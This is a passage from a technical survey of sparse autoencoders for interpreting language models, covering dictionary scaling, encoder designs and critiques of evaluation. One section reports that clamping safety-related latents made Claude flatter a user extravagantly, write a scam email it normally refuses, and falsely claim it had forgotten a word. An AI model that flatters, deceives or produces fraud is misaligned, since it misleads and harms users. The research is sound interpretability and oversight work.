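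This shows that the atoms are not specific to one training run. But the two models learned from the same text, so regularities in the text could explain some of the agreement. Having eight times as many latents as neurons to choose from also makes a close match more likely. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that finding the same latent again does not confirm what it means.

As the dictionaries grew, single latents gave way to several more specific ones, which Anthropic calls feature splitting. For example, the dictionary with 512 atoms had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 atoms had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded to strings that decode into ordinary text, though the researchers did not see this pattern at first. The dictionary with 16,384 atoms had many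 more base64 latents. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

The L1 penalty alone can encourage splitting. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics text" as two directions at right angles, each with weight 1. Coding them with separate atoms gives a penalty of 2. A single atom halfway between them reproduces the same vector with a weight of about 1.41, so the penalty is lower whenever the two occur together. A larger dictionary has more atoms available for such combinations. The code then becomes more like what Földiák called a local code, with one unit for each case.

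Anthropic accepted that its penalty might be too strong in this respect, but thought the model probably represents some combinations separately. If the model only added the effects of "the" and "physics text", it would favour every word that can follow "the" and every word common in physics. A separate representation of the combination would let it favour the physics nouns that follow "the". The finer latents did make more specific predictions. A general latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words like "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

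Feature splitting makes it harder to say how many features a model has. Anthropic conjectured that the true features form tight clusters, which a small dictionary can usefully summarize, but allowed that there may be no correct number. Similarly, when Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction error changed smoothly, with no sudden bend to suggest that one level of sparsity was right.

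### No known features and an incomplete reconstruction

Neither team could check whether its SAEs had recovered a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. Cunningham and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that an L1 penalty can recover known sources from artificial data. Anthropic found no single measure of success that it considered satisfactory. On one candidate, the total information needed to describe the data and the SAE, dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token sometimes scored best. Its researchers instead combined their own inspection with reconstruction error, the number of active latents, and tests on toy models. They took no position on whether models are really made of such features or whether features are just a convenient description.

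Both SAEs also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if there were 40 equally likely options, so this is a large loss from changing one layer.

Anthropic measured the same kind of loss on a different scale, where 0% means the reconstruction is no better than deleting the neuron layer and 100% means it works as well as the original layer. The main dictionary reached 79%, and the largest, with 32 times as many atoms, reached 94.5%. Anthropic warned that these percentages probably make the reconstructions look better than they are, because deleting the layer is a very weak baseline. It also expected that a long tail of rare features would make each further percentage point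 harder to gain. Some of the 79% may come from weak activations, which were the hardest to interpret.

In Nanda's replication, a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret, and on one input 95% of them were active at once.

Anthropic thought that applying SAEs to larger models would be mainly an engineering problem, though possibly an expensive one. An SAE with 100 times as many latents as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the language model itself.

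## Larger dictionaries and new designs, 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) reported on SAEs trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. The dictionaries came in three sizes, and the largest had 33,554,432 latents, 256 times as many as the largest in Anthropic's 2023 study.

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents were dead, here meaning never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

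| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Left alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | About 12 million |

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. A dictionary with N live latents had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have that chance. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

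### From the Golden Gate Bridge to Sacramento

The latents were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

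The researchers tested what these latents do by clamping them, which means fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped the bridge latent to ten times its highest natural value, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude. When they clamped the code latent to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. When they clamped it to a negative value, the model ignored a real bug and predicted what the corrected code would print.

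The effects match the labels, which the researchers had written before looking at any outputs. But ten times the natural maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so the demonstration shows that the atom can push the model towards the bridge and is weaker evidence of how the model uses that direction in ordinary text.

A second kind of experiment used natural activations. The model completed "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the researchers set the active latents to zero one at a time. The five latents that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt was about the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. This is better evidence that the model uses these directions, though Templeton and colleagues describe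 the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

As a broader check, they compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were much better for the latents. The researchers also measured whether the described concept was present when a latent was active. They found it harder to measure whether a latent is active whenever the concept is present. Judging how reliably a latent detects a concept requires both measurements.

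### Latents related to safety

The researchers also searched for latents connected with ways an AI system might cause harm, and found some for deception, flattery, manipulation, hidden weaknesses in code, scam emails and biological weapons. Clamping these latents usually had the expected effect. With the flattery latent at five times its maximum, the model called a user an unmatched genius for inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". With the scam latent raised, it wrote a fraudulent email that it would normally refuse to write.

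One experiment came closer to a practical use. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the model answered. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and said that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for honesty also led to a truthful answer. The experiment used only one prompt, and the researchers already knew that the first answer was false.

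Templeton and colleagues warned repeatedly against reading too much into these latents. They expected a model trained on stories of betrayal and killer robots to represent both, and noted that knowing about lies is different from lying. For example, latents for ghosts, confinement and dangerous AI became active when a user asked the model about itself, but the model might have been using them to explain that it was harmless. They said they had not shown that any of the latents were useful for safety. They were more interested in when such latents become active, for instance when a user tricks the model into breaking its rules.

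### The error that remains in GPT-4

In June, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for which they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. They used the TopK rule from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder, keeping only the k largest latent values for each token.

Up to 90% of the latents died in tests without countermeasures, but only 7% did in the 16-million-latent SAE. Initializing each latent's encoder direction to match its atom helped, as did an additional training objective that used dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed, so that the dead ones could start learning again.

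Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error depends on the total number of latents, n, and the number active per token, k:

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

Here L is the fraction of the variance left unexplained. The formula holds only when k is much smaller than the number of dimensions. The first term falls as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n, so it sets a floor. These are the values the formula gives:

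| Total latents | 32 active per token | 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

If the trend continued indefinitely, no dictionary could explain more than about 80% of the variance with 32 active latents. The researchers had not been sure that the error would have a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

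The researchers also replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text, because the fraction of variance explained does not measure how much the missing part matters to the model. With this replacement, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute. Predictions improve slowly as training compute grows, so a modest loss of accuracy corresponds to a large cut in compute.

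The same SAE scores 98.2% on Anthropic's 2023 scale, which compares a reconstruction with deleting the activations. This baseline inflates the score especially here, because deleting the residual stream destroys the model's performance.

### Choosing which latents are on

TopK was one of several designs that appeared within about a year, mostly in response to shrinkage. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's activation determines both whether its atom is used and how much. The L1 penalty is needed to limit which atoms are used, but it also distorts how much of each is used.

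Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore split the encoder into two paths. For one latent, the activation is

f = [1 if w·(x − b) + g > 0, otherwise 0] × ReLU(s w·(x − b) + m)

where w is the encoder direction, b is the SAE's baseline vector, and g, s and m are learned numbers. The first factor is a gate that turns the latent on or off, and the second sets its size. The L1 penalty applies only to the quantity inside the gate. It still pulls that quantity down, but the code uses only whether it is positive, so the size is free to take the value that gives the best reconstruction.

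An on-off gate provides no useful gradient for training, since a small change in its weights usually doesn't change its output. The training objective therefore includes an extra term that measures how well the gate's values, before they become 0 or 1, would reconstruct the activations. This term increases the compute needed for each training step by about 50%, so the researchers compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more latents. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a similar quality of reconstruction.

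A simpler remedy is to train an ordinary SAE and then enlarge its activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this recovers only part of the improvement, because the penalty affects the directions the SAE learns as well as the sizes of its activations.

The two paths share the direction w, so a Gated SAE is equivalent to a single encoder with an activation function called JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. JumpReLU SAEs, from the same group later in 2024, use this function directly and learn a threshold for each latent. They replace the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty for each active latent, which avoids shrinkage, as it did in Rehn and Sommer's model of V1. However, the number of active latents changes in jumps, so training has to estimate a gradient from the activations close to the threshold.

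TopK also avoids shrinkage, because it has no penalty. Gao and colleagues checked this by keeping the atoms and the set of active latents fixed and searching for better activations. For ordinary SAEs, the best activations were larger on average than the ones the SAE had produced, but for TopK they were not. TopK's weakness is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, shares the budget across a batch of tokens. With an average of k latents per token, a batch of 1,000 tokens keeps its 1,000 × k largest activations, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Tokens don't come in such batches in ordinary use, so the trained SAE applies a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches.

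The table applies each rule to two tokens and four latents.

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Values before the rule | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| ReLU with a threshold of 1 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gated or JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

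ReLU subtracts its threshold from every activation above it. An ordinary SAE could compensate by amplifying its inputs, but the L1 penalty discourages this. TopK keeps the same number of latents for every token, so it can drop a strong latent on one token and keep a weak one on another. None of these rules makes the latents compete as the units did in the 1996 network.

### The curve that became a scoreboard

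Researchers compared their new designs by training several SAEs of each with different penalties or values of k, then plotting reconstruction quality against L0, the average number of active latents. This produced a curve for each design, and the better design was the one with higher quality at every level of sparsity. Some papers measured quality by squared error, and others used loss recovered, Anthropic's percentage scale.

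Such curves are convenient because they require no human judgement or knowledge of the true features. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described L0 and loss recovered as metrics that take little compute. Gated SAEs outperformed ordinary SAEs on these metrics. TopK roughly matched Gated on squared error and did best overall in OpenAI's tests. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK then improved on TopK's reconstruction, but its results against JumpReLU were mixed when the measure was the language model's predictions.

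A dictionary can have a better curve without being more useful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited atoms, which could assign one to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, a local code in Földiák's sense, but it would find no structure in the activations.

Anthropic had a milder version of this problem when its researchers tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function. The scores improved, but the latents were harder to interpret, and the researchers did not know why.

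Rajamanoharan and colleagues had human raters compare ordinary SAEs with Gated SAEs, which halved the number of active latents. The raters, all authors or colleagues, marked 342 latents as interpretable, uninterpretable or possibly interpretable, without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher, with an interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the two kinds were similarly interpretable.

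OpenAI's other measures gave conflicting results on the best number of active latents, k. As k increased, simple text patterns described the latents less well, but individual latents better predicted known properties such as sentiment. Deleting a latent also affected fewer of the possible next tokens, which suggests a more specific role. These trends reversed when k came close to the number of dimensions.

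An SAE can also be trained at one level of sparsity and used at another. Google DeepMind kept trained dictionaries but replaced their encoders with a search for the best code. The dictionaries from denser SAEs were better even when the search was limited to sparse codes. OpenAI likewise found that training an SAE with a weak sparsity penalty and then discarding small activations was sometimes better than training it with a strong penalty. Each point on the curve therefore reflects the combined performance of a dictionary and an encoder, which Coates and Ng had studied separately in 2011.

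### Gemma Scope and other public dictionaries

Training an SAE on a large model requires access to its activations and a lot of computing power. Public dictionaries removed much of this burden for researchers outside the large companies. Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every residual stream layer of GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019, and OpenAI later published its own SAEs for the same model, along with the code used to train them.

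OpenAI published a website where anyone could look at the latents of its largest GPT-4 SAE and the texts that activate them. Anthropic provided a similar browser for Claude. Outsiders could check whether a label fitted the examples, but they couldn't run either model with a latent changed, because the models were private.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The SAEs cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, including the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP blocks, and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Some layers have SAEs with several dictionary sizes, so researchers can study how latents split as dictionaries grow without having to train their own SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 followed for newer models. Llama Scope, from another group, provided 256 SAEs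 for an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

With both the model and the dictionary available, independent researchers no longer had to rely on examples selected by the people who trained the SAE. They could edit a latent and measure the effects on the output, including unwanted ones. They could also train a linear probe on the same activations and see whether the SAE outperformed it.

### How quickly the field grew

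Templeton and colleagues list 13 works that had built on the 2023 papers by May 2024, not counting separate studies of how latents interact. The 13 works include two remedies for shrinkage, studies of a board game model and an image model, and several papers on the limits of the method. Many were blog posts, and Templeton and colleagues do not claim the list is complete.

Interpretability teams at three of the largest AI companies were working on SAEs at the same time. Anthropic called scaling SAEs a major priority, and its paper on Claude had 26 authors, including Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the other main study of 2023. Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the basic science of SAEs. By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

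### What researchers expected from it

The Anthropic researchers hoped that latents would one day reliably show whether a model was lying, and help to detect and stop very harmful behaviour, such as assistance with biological weapons. They also hoped interpretability could be a "test set for safety", a check on whether a model that seems safe during training will stay safe in use. Gao and colleagues named steering, detecting anomalies and tracing computations as possible uses, and left them for later work.

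Several of these expectations could be tested right away on tasks with known answers, against methods that need no dictionary. The comparisons in the two largest studies were limited:

| Expected use | Simple rival | Comparison in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known property, such as harmful content | A linear probe trained on labelled activations | Gao and colleagues: single latents against single coordinates of the activations |
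| Steering a model's behaviour | The difference between activations on contrasting prompts | Templeton and colleagues: a few cases, with very few prompts |
| Finding concepts nobody thought to look for | Another language model reading the outputs | None |

OpenAI compared latents with single coordinates on 61 classification tasks, using the latent that best predicted the answer for each task. The latents did substantially better. But single coordinates are a weak baseline, since their interpretability scores were no higher than those of random directions in the 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues. A linear probe is a stronger baseline because it can combine all the coordinates, and an engineer building a detector would try it first.

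Anthropic compared its latents with directions that use all the coordinates. The researchers took the prompts they had used to find a latent and subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most strongly, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. However, the SAE had been trained on a huge amount of text, while the subtraction used only one or a few prompts. The researchers acknowledged that more examples might change the result, and that they did not yet know whether the SAE's advantage mattered in practice.

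In Google DeepMind's early steering experiments, directions built from latents worked better than existing ones in some cases, but in others the team struggled to match them.

Finding unexpected concepts is a more natural use for a dictionary, because someone has to choose a concept before training a probe for it. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted the inner conflict latent, for example. They add that a dictionary is trained once and can then be searched for many concepts with little compute. These advantages would justify the compute spent on training if the latents revealed something about a model that less compute-intensive methods had missed. The forgotten word example did not do this, because anyone who knows how transformers work could tell that the model's claim was false.

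## Do sparse autoencoders recover the network's own features?

Most planned uses of SAEs assume that their latents correspond to the network's own features. Nobody has a list of those features to check against, so between 2024 and 2026 researchers tested consequences of the assumption. A latent that stands for a concept should be active whenever the concept is present. Dictionaries of different sizes, or from different training runs, should largely agree. Scores meant to measure success should fall when the network has learned nothing, or when part of the SAE is random.

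### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes to find the direction that encodes each letter in a model's activations, then looked for matching SAE latents. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" was active, and its atom included part of the "starts with S" direction. The researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general one.

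Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "short", so "short" is (1, 1) and other S words are (1, 0). If the dictionary's atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructing "short" takes both, and the L1 penalty is 2. If the second atom is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that atom alone reconstructs "short" with a weight of 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, so training favours the second, where the atom for "short" has absorbed the S direction. The encoder can keep the S latent off for "short" by using the direction (1, −1) for that latent, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

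Similar arithmetic explains why latents split as dictionaries grow. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent survives and its strongest activations all fit its label. The exceptions appear only when someone searches for cases where the latent should activate but doesn't. Limiting the number of active latents doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, since "short" needs one latent with absorption and two without. Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption in hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to fix it.

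Absorption doesn't necessarily lose information, and a reader who knew which latents had absorbed a concept could combine them to detect it. A program can list every word that should activate a spelling latent, but no such list exists for deception, so a latent that seems to detect deception could have exceptions nobody knows about.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method called stitching, and measuring the reconstruction error.

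If an activation vector is (1, 1) and a small SAE's dictionary contains only the atom (1, 0), the squared error is 1. Adding a latent from a larger SAE that contributes (0, 1) reduces the error to zero, because it supplies a component the small SAE lacked. Adding a latent that contributes (1, 0) instead gives (2, 0) and raises the squared error to 2. This latent duplicates the existing one, so it can only replace it. The larger SAEs contained latents of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

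To test whether latents can be broken down, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each atom from a few more general ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Latents from a large SAE often turned out to be combinations of latents from a smaller one.

This doesn't prove that the Einstein latent is an artefact. The same three parts describe Max Planck, and a model that answers questions about relativity has to tell the two apart. The meta-SAE explained only a little over half the variance in the atoms, so the rest could contain what is specific to Einstein. The network may use both the shared parts and the part specific to Einstein.

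A common reply is that several dictionaries can be valid at different scales, as a map can show either regions or towns. Leask and colleagues accept a version of this and suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. That is reasonable for someone who wants a useful description. Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to list all of a model's features and show that no feature for deception takes part in a computation. The reply is less help for that goal, because a list at one scale may omit what matters at another.

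### Different runs and different wording

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and paired the latents of different runs by the similarity of their weights. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents across runs. TopK SAEs overlapped less across runs than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

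Two runs can have low agreement even if every latent is correct. If the layer had 437,000 equally common features and each run learned a random 131,000 of them, the runs would share 30%. But real features are not equally common, and SAEs tend to learn the common ones first, which should raise agreement above 30%. So some of the disagreement probably comes from runs dividing up the same activations differently. The uniqueness theorems from signal processing don't rule this out, because they require exact reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful decomposition rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

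Even within a single SAE, a latent can also be active on a text but not on a paraphrase of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the latents active on the original stayed active. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, the chance that a rare latent stayed active fell from about 65% to 50% when k was raised from 32 to 128. Dictionary width made little difference. Reconstruction, the usual measure of SAE quality, improved over the same range of k even though rare latents became less reliable.

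Rare latents often rank just above the TopK cutoff, so a small change in the activations can push another latent ahead of them. Some rare latents may track exact wording, in which case they should switch off when the wording changes. But latents close to the cutoff dropped out far more often than those well above it, which suggests that the TopK rule causes much of the loss.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

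In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) showed that much of an SAE's error, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, is predictable. Researchers had often treated this error as noise. A linear function of the activation vector predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

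An SAE's error could be a linear function of the activations x for two reasons. If the SAE shrinks every reconstruction by 10%, it leaves an error of 0.1x. If it has no atom for some feature, it leaves out that feature's contribution, which a linear function can recover if the feature's direction is at right angles to the others. The linear part of the error may therefore contain features that a larger dictionary would find. Engels and colleagues found fewer such features in the non-linear part, which seems to come more from the SAE itself. However, both parts made the language model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

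SAEs may be poorly suited to representing some of the missing structure. Engels and other colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE has to cover a circle with several atoms, each for a different stretch, even though the network may treat it as one two-dimensional feature. A larger dictionary would divide the circle more finely without representing its shape.

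### Transformers with random weights

In 2023, Anthropic had compared SAEs trained on its one-layer model with SAEs trained on a copy with shuffled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this kind of test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four alternatives:

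- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens
- the model's own weights from before training
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared

They trained TopK SAEs on all of them, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens in new examples fitted the descriptions.

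In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as models grew. The random models' reconstruction scores were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Heap and colleagues could not meaningfully compare loss recovered, because a random transformer predicts text badly even with its original activations.

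A random network can pass on structure that is already in the text. Suppose each input vector is a combination of some directions, x = Dz, where z is a sparse code. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same code with different directions. An SAE may therefore find this code even if the network has learned nothing. In toy experiments, small random networks also seemed to make their inputs easier to code sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in real transformers.

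Token entropy, a different measure, did distinguish trained models from random ones. For each latent, the researchers measured the entropy of its activation across different tokens, using the texts that activated it most. A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, so their latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens.

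Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is. The control's latents also had high entropy, because they had no consistent tokens to respond to. Entropy is more informative when combined with the interpretability score, since a latent that responds to many tokens and still fits a short description is unlikely to be a simple token detector.

Heap and colleagues criticise averages that miss the difference between trained and random models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones. SAEs can separate trained from random models clearly when researchers know what the network should represent. For instance, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. In Anthropic's study, effects on a model's output had also distinguished the trained and shuffled models.

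Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another weakness in the automated test by examining results stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing public SAEs. The test's positive examples were usually centred on the token that most strongly activated the latent. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the descriptions at all, scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models given the descriptions scored 0.838.

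Chen had to reconstruct the marked positions from the website's code, but a rule that used only the number of marks still scored 0.969. The language models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. On text without that cue, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right descriptions, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but a high score on the stored examples is poor evidence of that.

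### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and put the randomness into the SAE. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents, and built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, but a trained encoder.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, so it learns only the atoms and the thresholds.
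- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random atoms and may adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They tested probing by picking the single latent that best separates examples of a concept from other text and training a classifier on it. They tested editing with RAVEL, which replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents.

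| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did this well on all three measures. Across three layers and two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

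The baselines are also less random than they sound. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. Their good scores show that useful detectors don't need learned atoms. Similarly, Coates and Ng found in 2011 that random patches worked almost as well as a learned dictionary. The frozen decoder's atoms also partly reflected the data, because the researchers drew them to match the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random atoms, explained variance fell to 0.43.

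The frozen encoder is the fairest baseline for interpretability and probing. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. Its probing score of 0.64 was clearly below the trained SAE's 0.72 but well above chance. With tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by luck.

An atom in the soft-frozen decoder can contain a large part of a learned feature. It can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still turn to a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to the first, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random atom has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature, but their calculation applies to the starting directions, before the atoms have turned.

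The researchers then tightened the limit by requiring a similarity of 0.95, which allows each atom a component of at most about 0.31 in a new direction. Under this limit, editing scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. These results support their main point better than the original ones do, because editing lost little even when the atoms could barely change.

The editing scores at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B are less informative. Nearly all the SAEs there, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving the others. The baselines match the trained SAEs in these cases because none of them edits facts well.

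Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs, and the evidence supports about that much. A trained SAE usually beats the baselines, but a high score alone is little evidence of what training contributed. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train all three baselines and report the difference on each measure.

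### What planted features can show

In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues described at the start, some planted features were much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, despite an explained variance of about 0.71. When all features were equally common, the gap between designs was even wider. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while the other three designs recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK, for example, found only three features.

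TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered, so the other designs' failures came from the designs themselves. The researchers suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative codes because it strictly limits how many latents can be active for each input. But on real activations, partly random TopK SAEs were again competitive with fully trained ones, so TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models.

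One objection is that the artificial data may not resemble a language model. Korznikov and colleagues reply that their features occur independently, and that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. This is plausible, but their test was unusually hard in another way. In compressed sensing, the estimated number of dimensions needed grows with k log(p/k), where k is the number of active features and p is the total number. This is about 101 for their artificial data, which had only 100 dimensions. For their Gemma SAEs, with 160 of 73,728 latents active, it is about 980, and the layer has 2,304 dimensions. By this rough measure, the Gemma layer has more dimensions relative to the number needed than the artificial data had, if the network has about as many features as the SAE has latents.

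Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, show how much feature recovery can depend on how the artificial data is made. They built data from 16 directions in eight dimensions and gave SAEs the same information in different coordinates, some of which stretched certain dimensions by up to 100 times. At that extreme, squared error weights a mistake in the most stretched dimension 10,000 times as heavily as an equal mistake in an unstretched one. Recovery was 0.84 when the SAE trained in the coordinates where the features had been created, and about 0.5 when the two sets of coordinates were furthest apart. Creating the features in different coordinates reversed which coordinates worked best for training. Nobody knows which coordinates suit a real model's features, so neither success nor failure on planted features transfers directly to real models.

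### SAEBench and its audit

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues brought many of these tests together in SAEBench, which became the standard way to compare SAE designs. It includes probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, and checks for specific problems such as absorption. Two further tests delete latents. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has learned a false association, for example that all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for gender are set to zero. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents most important for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories.

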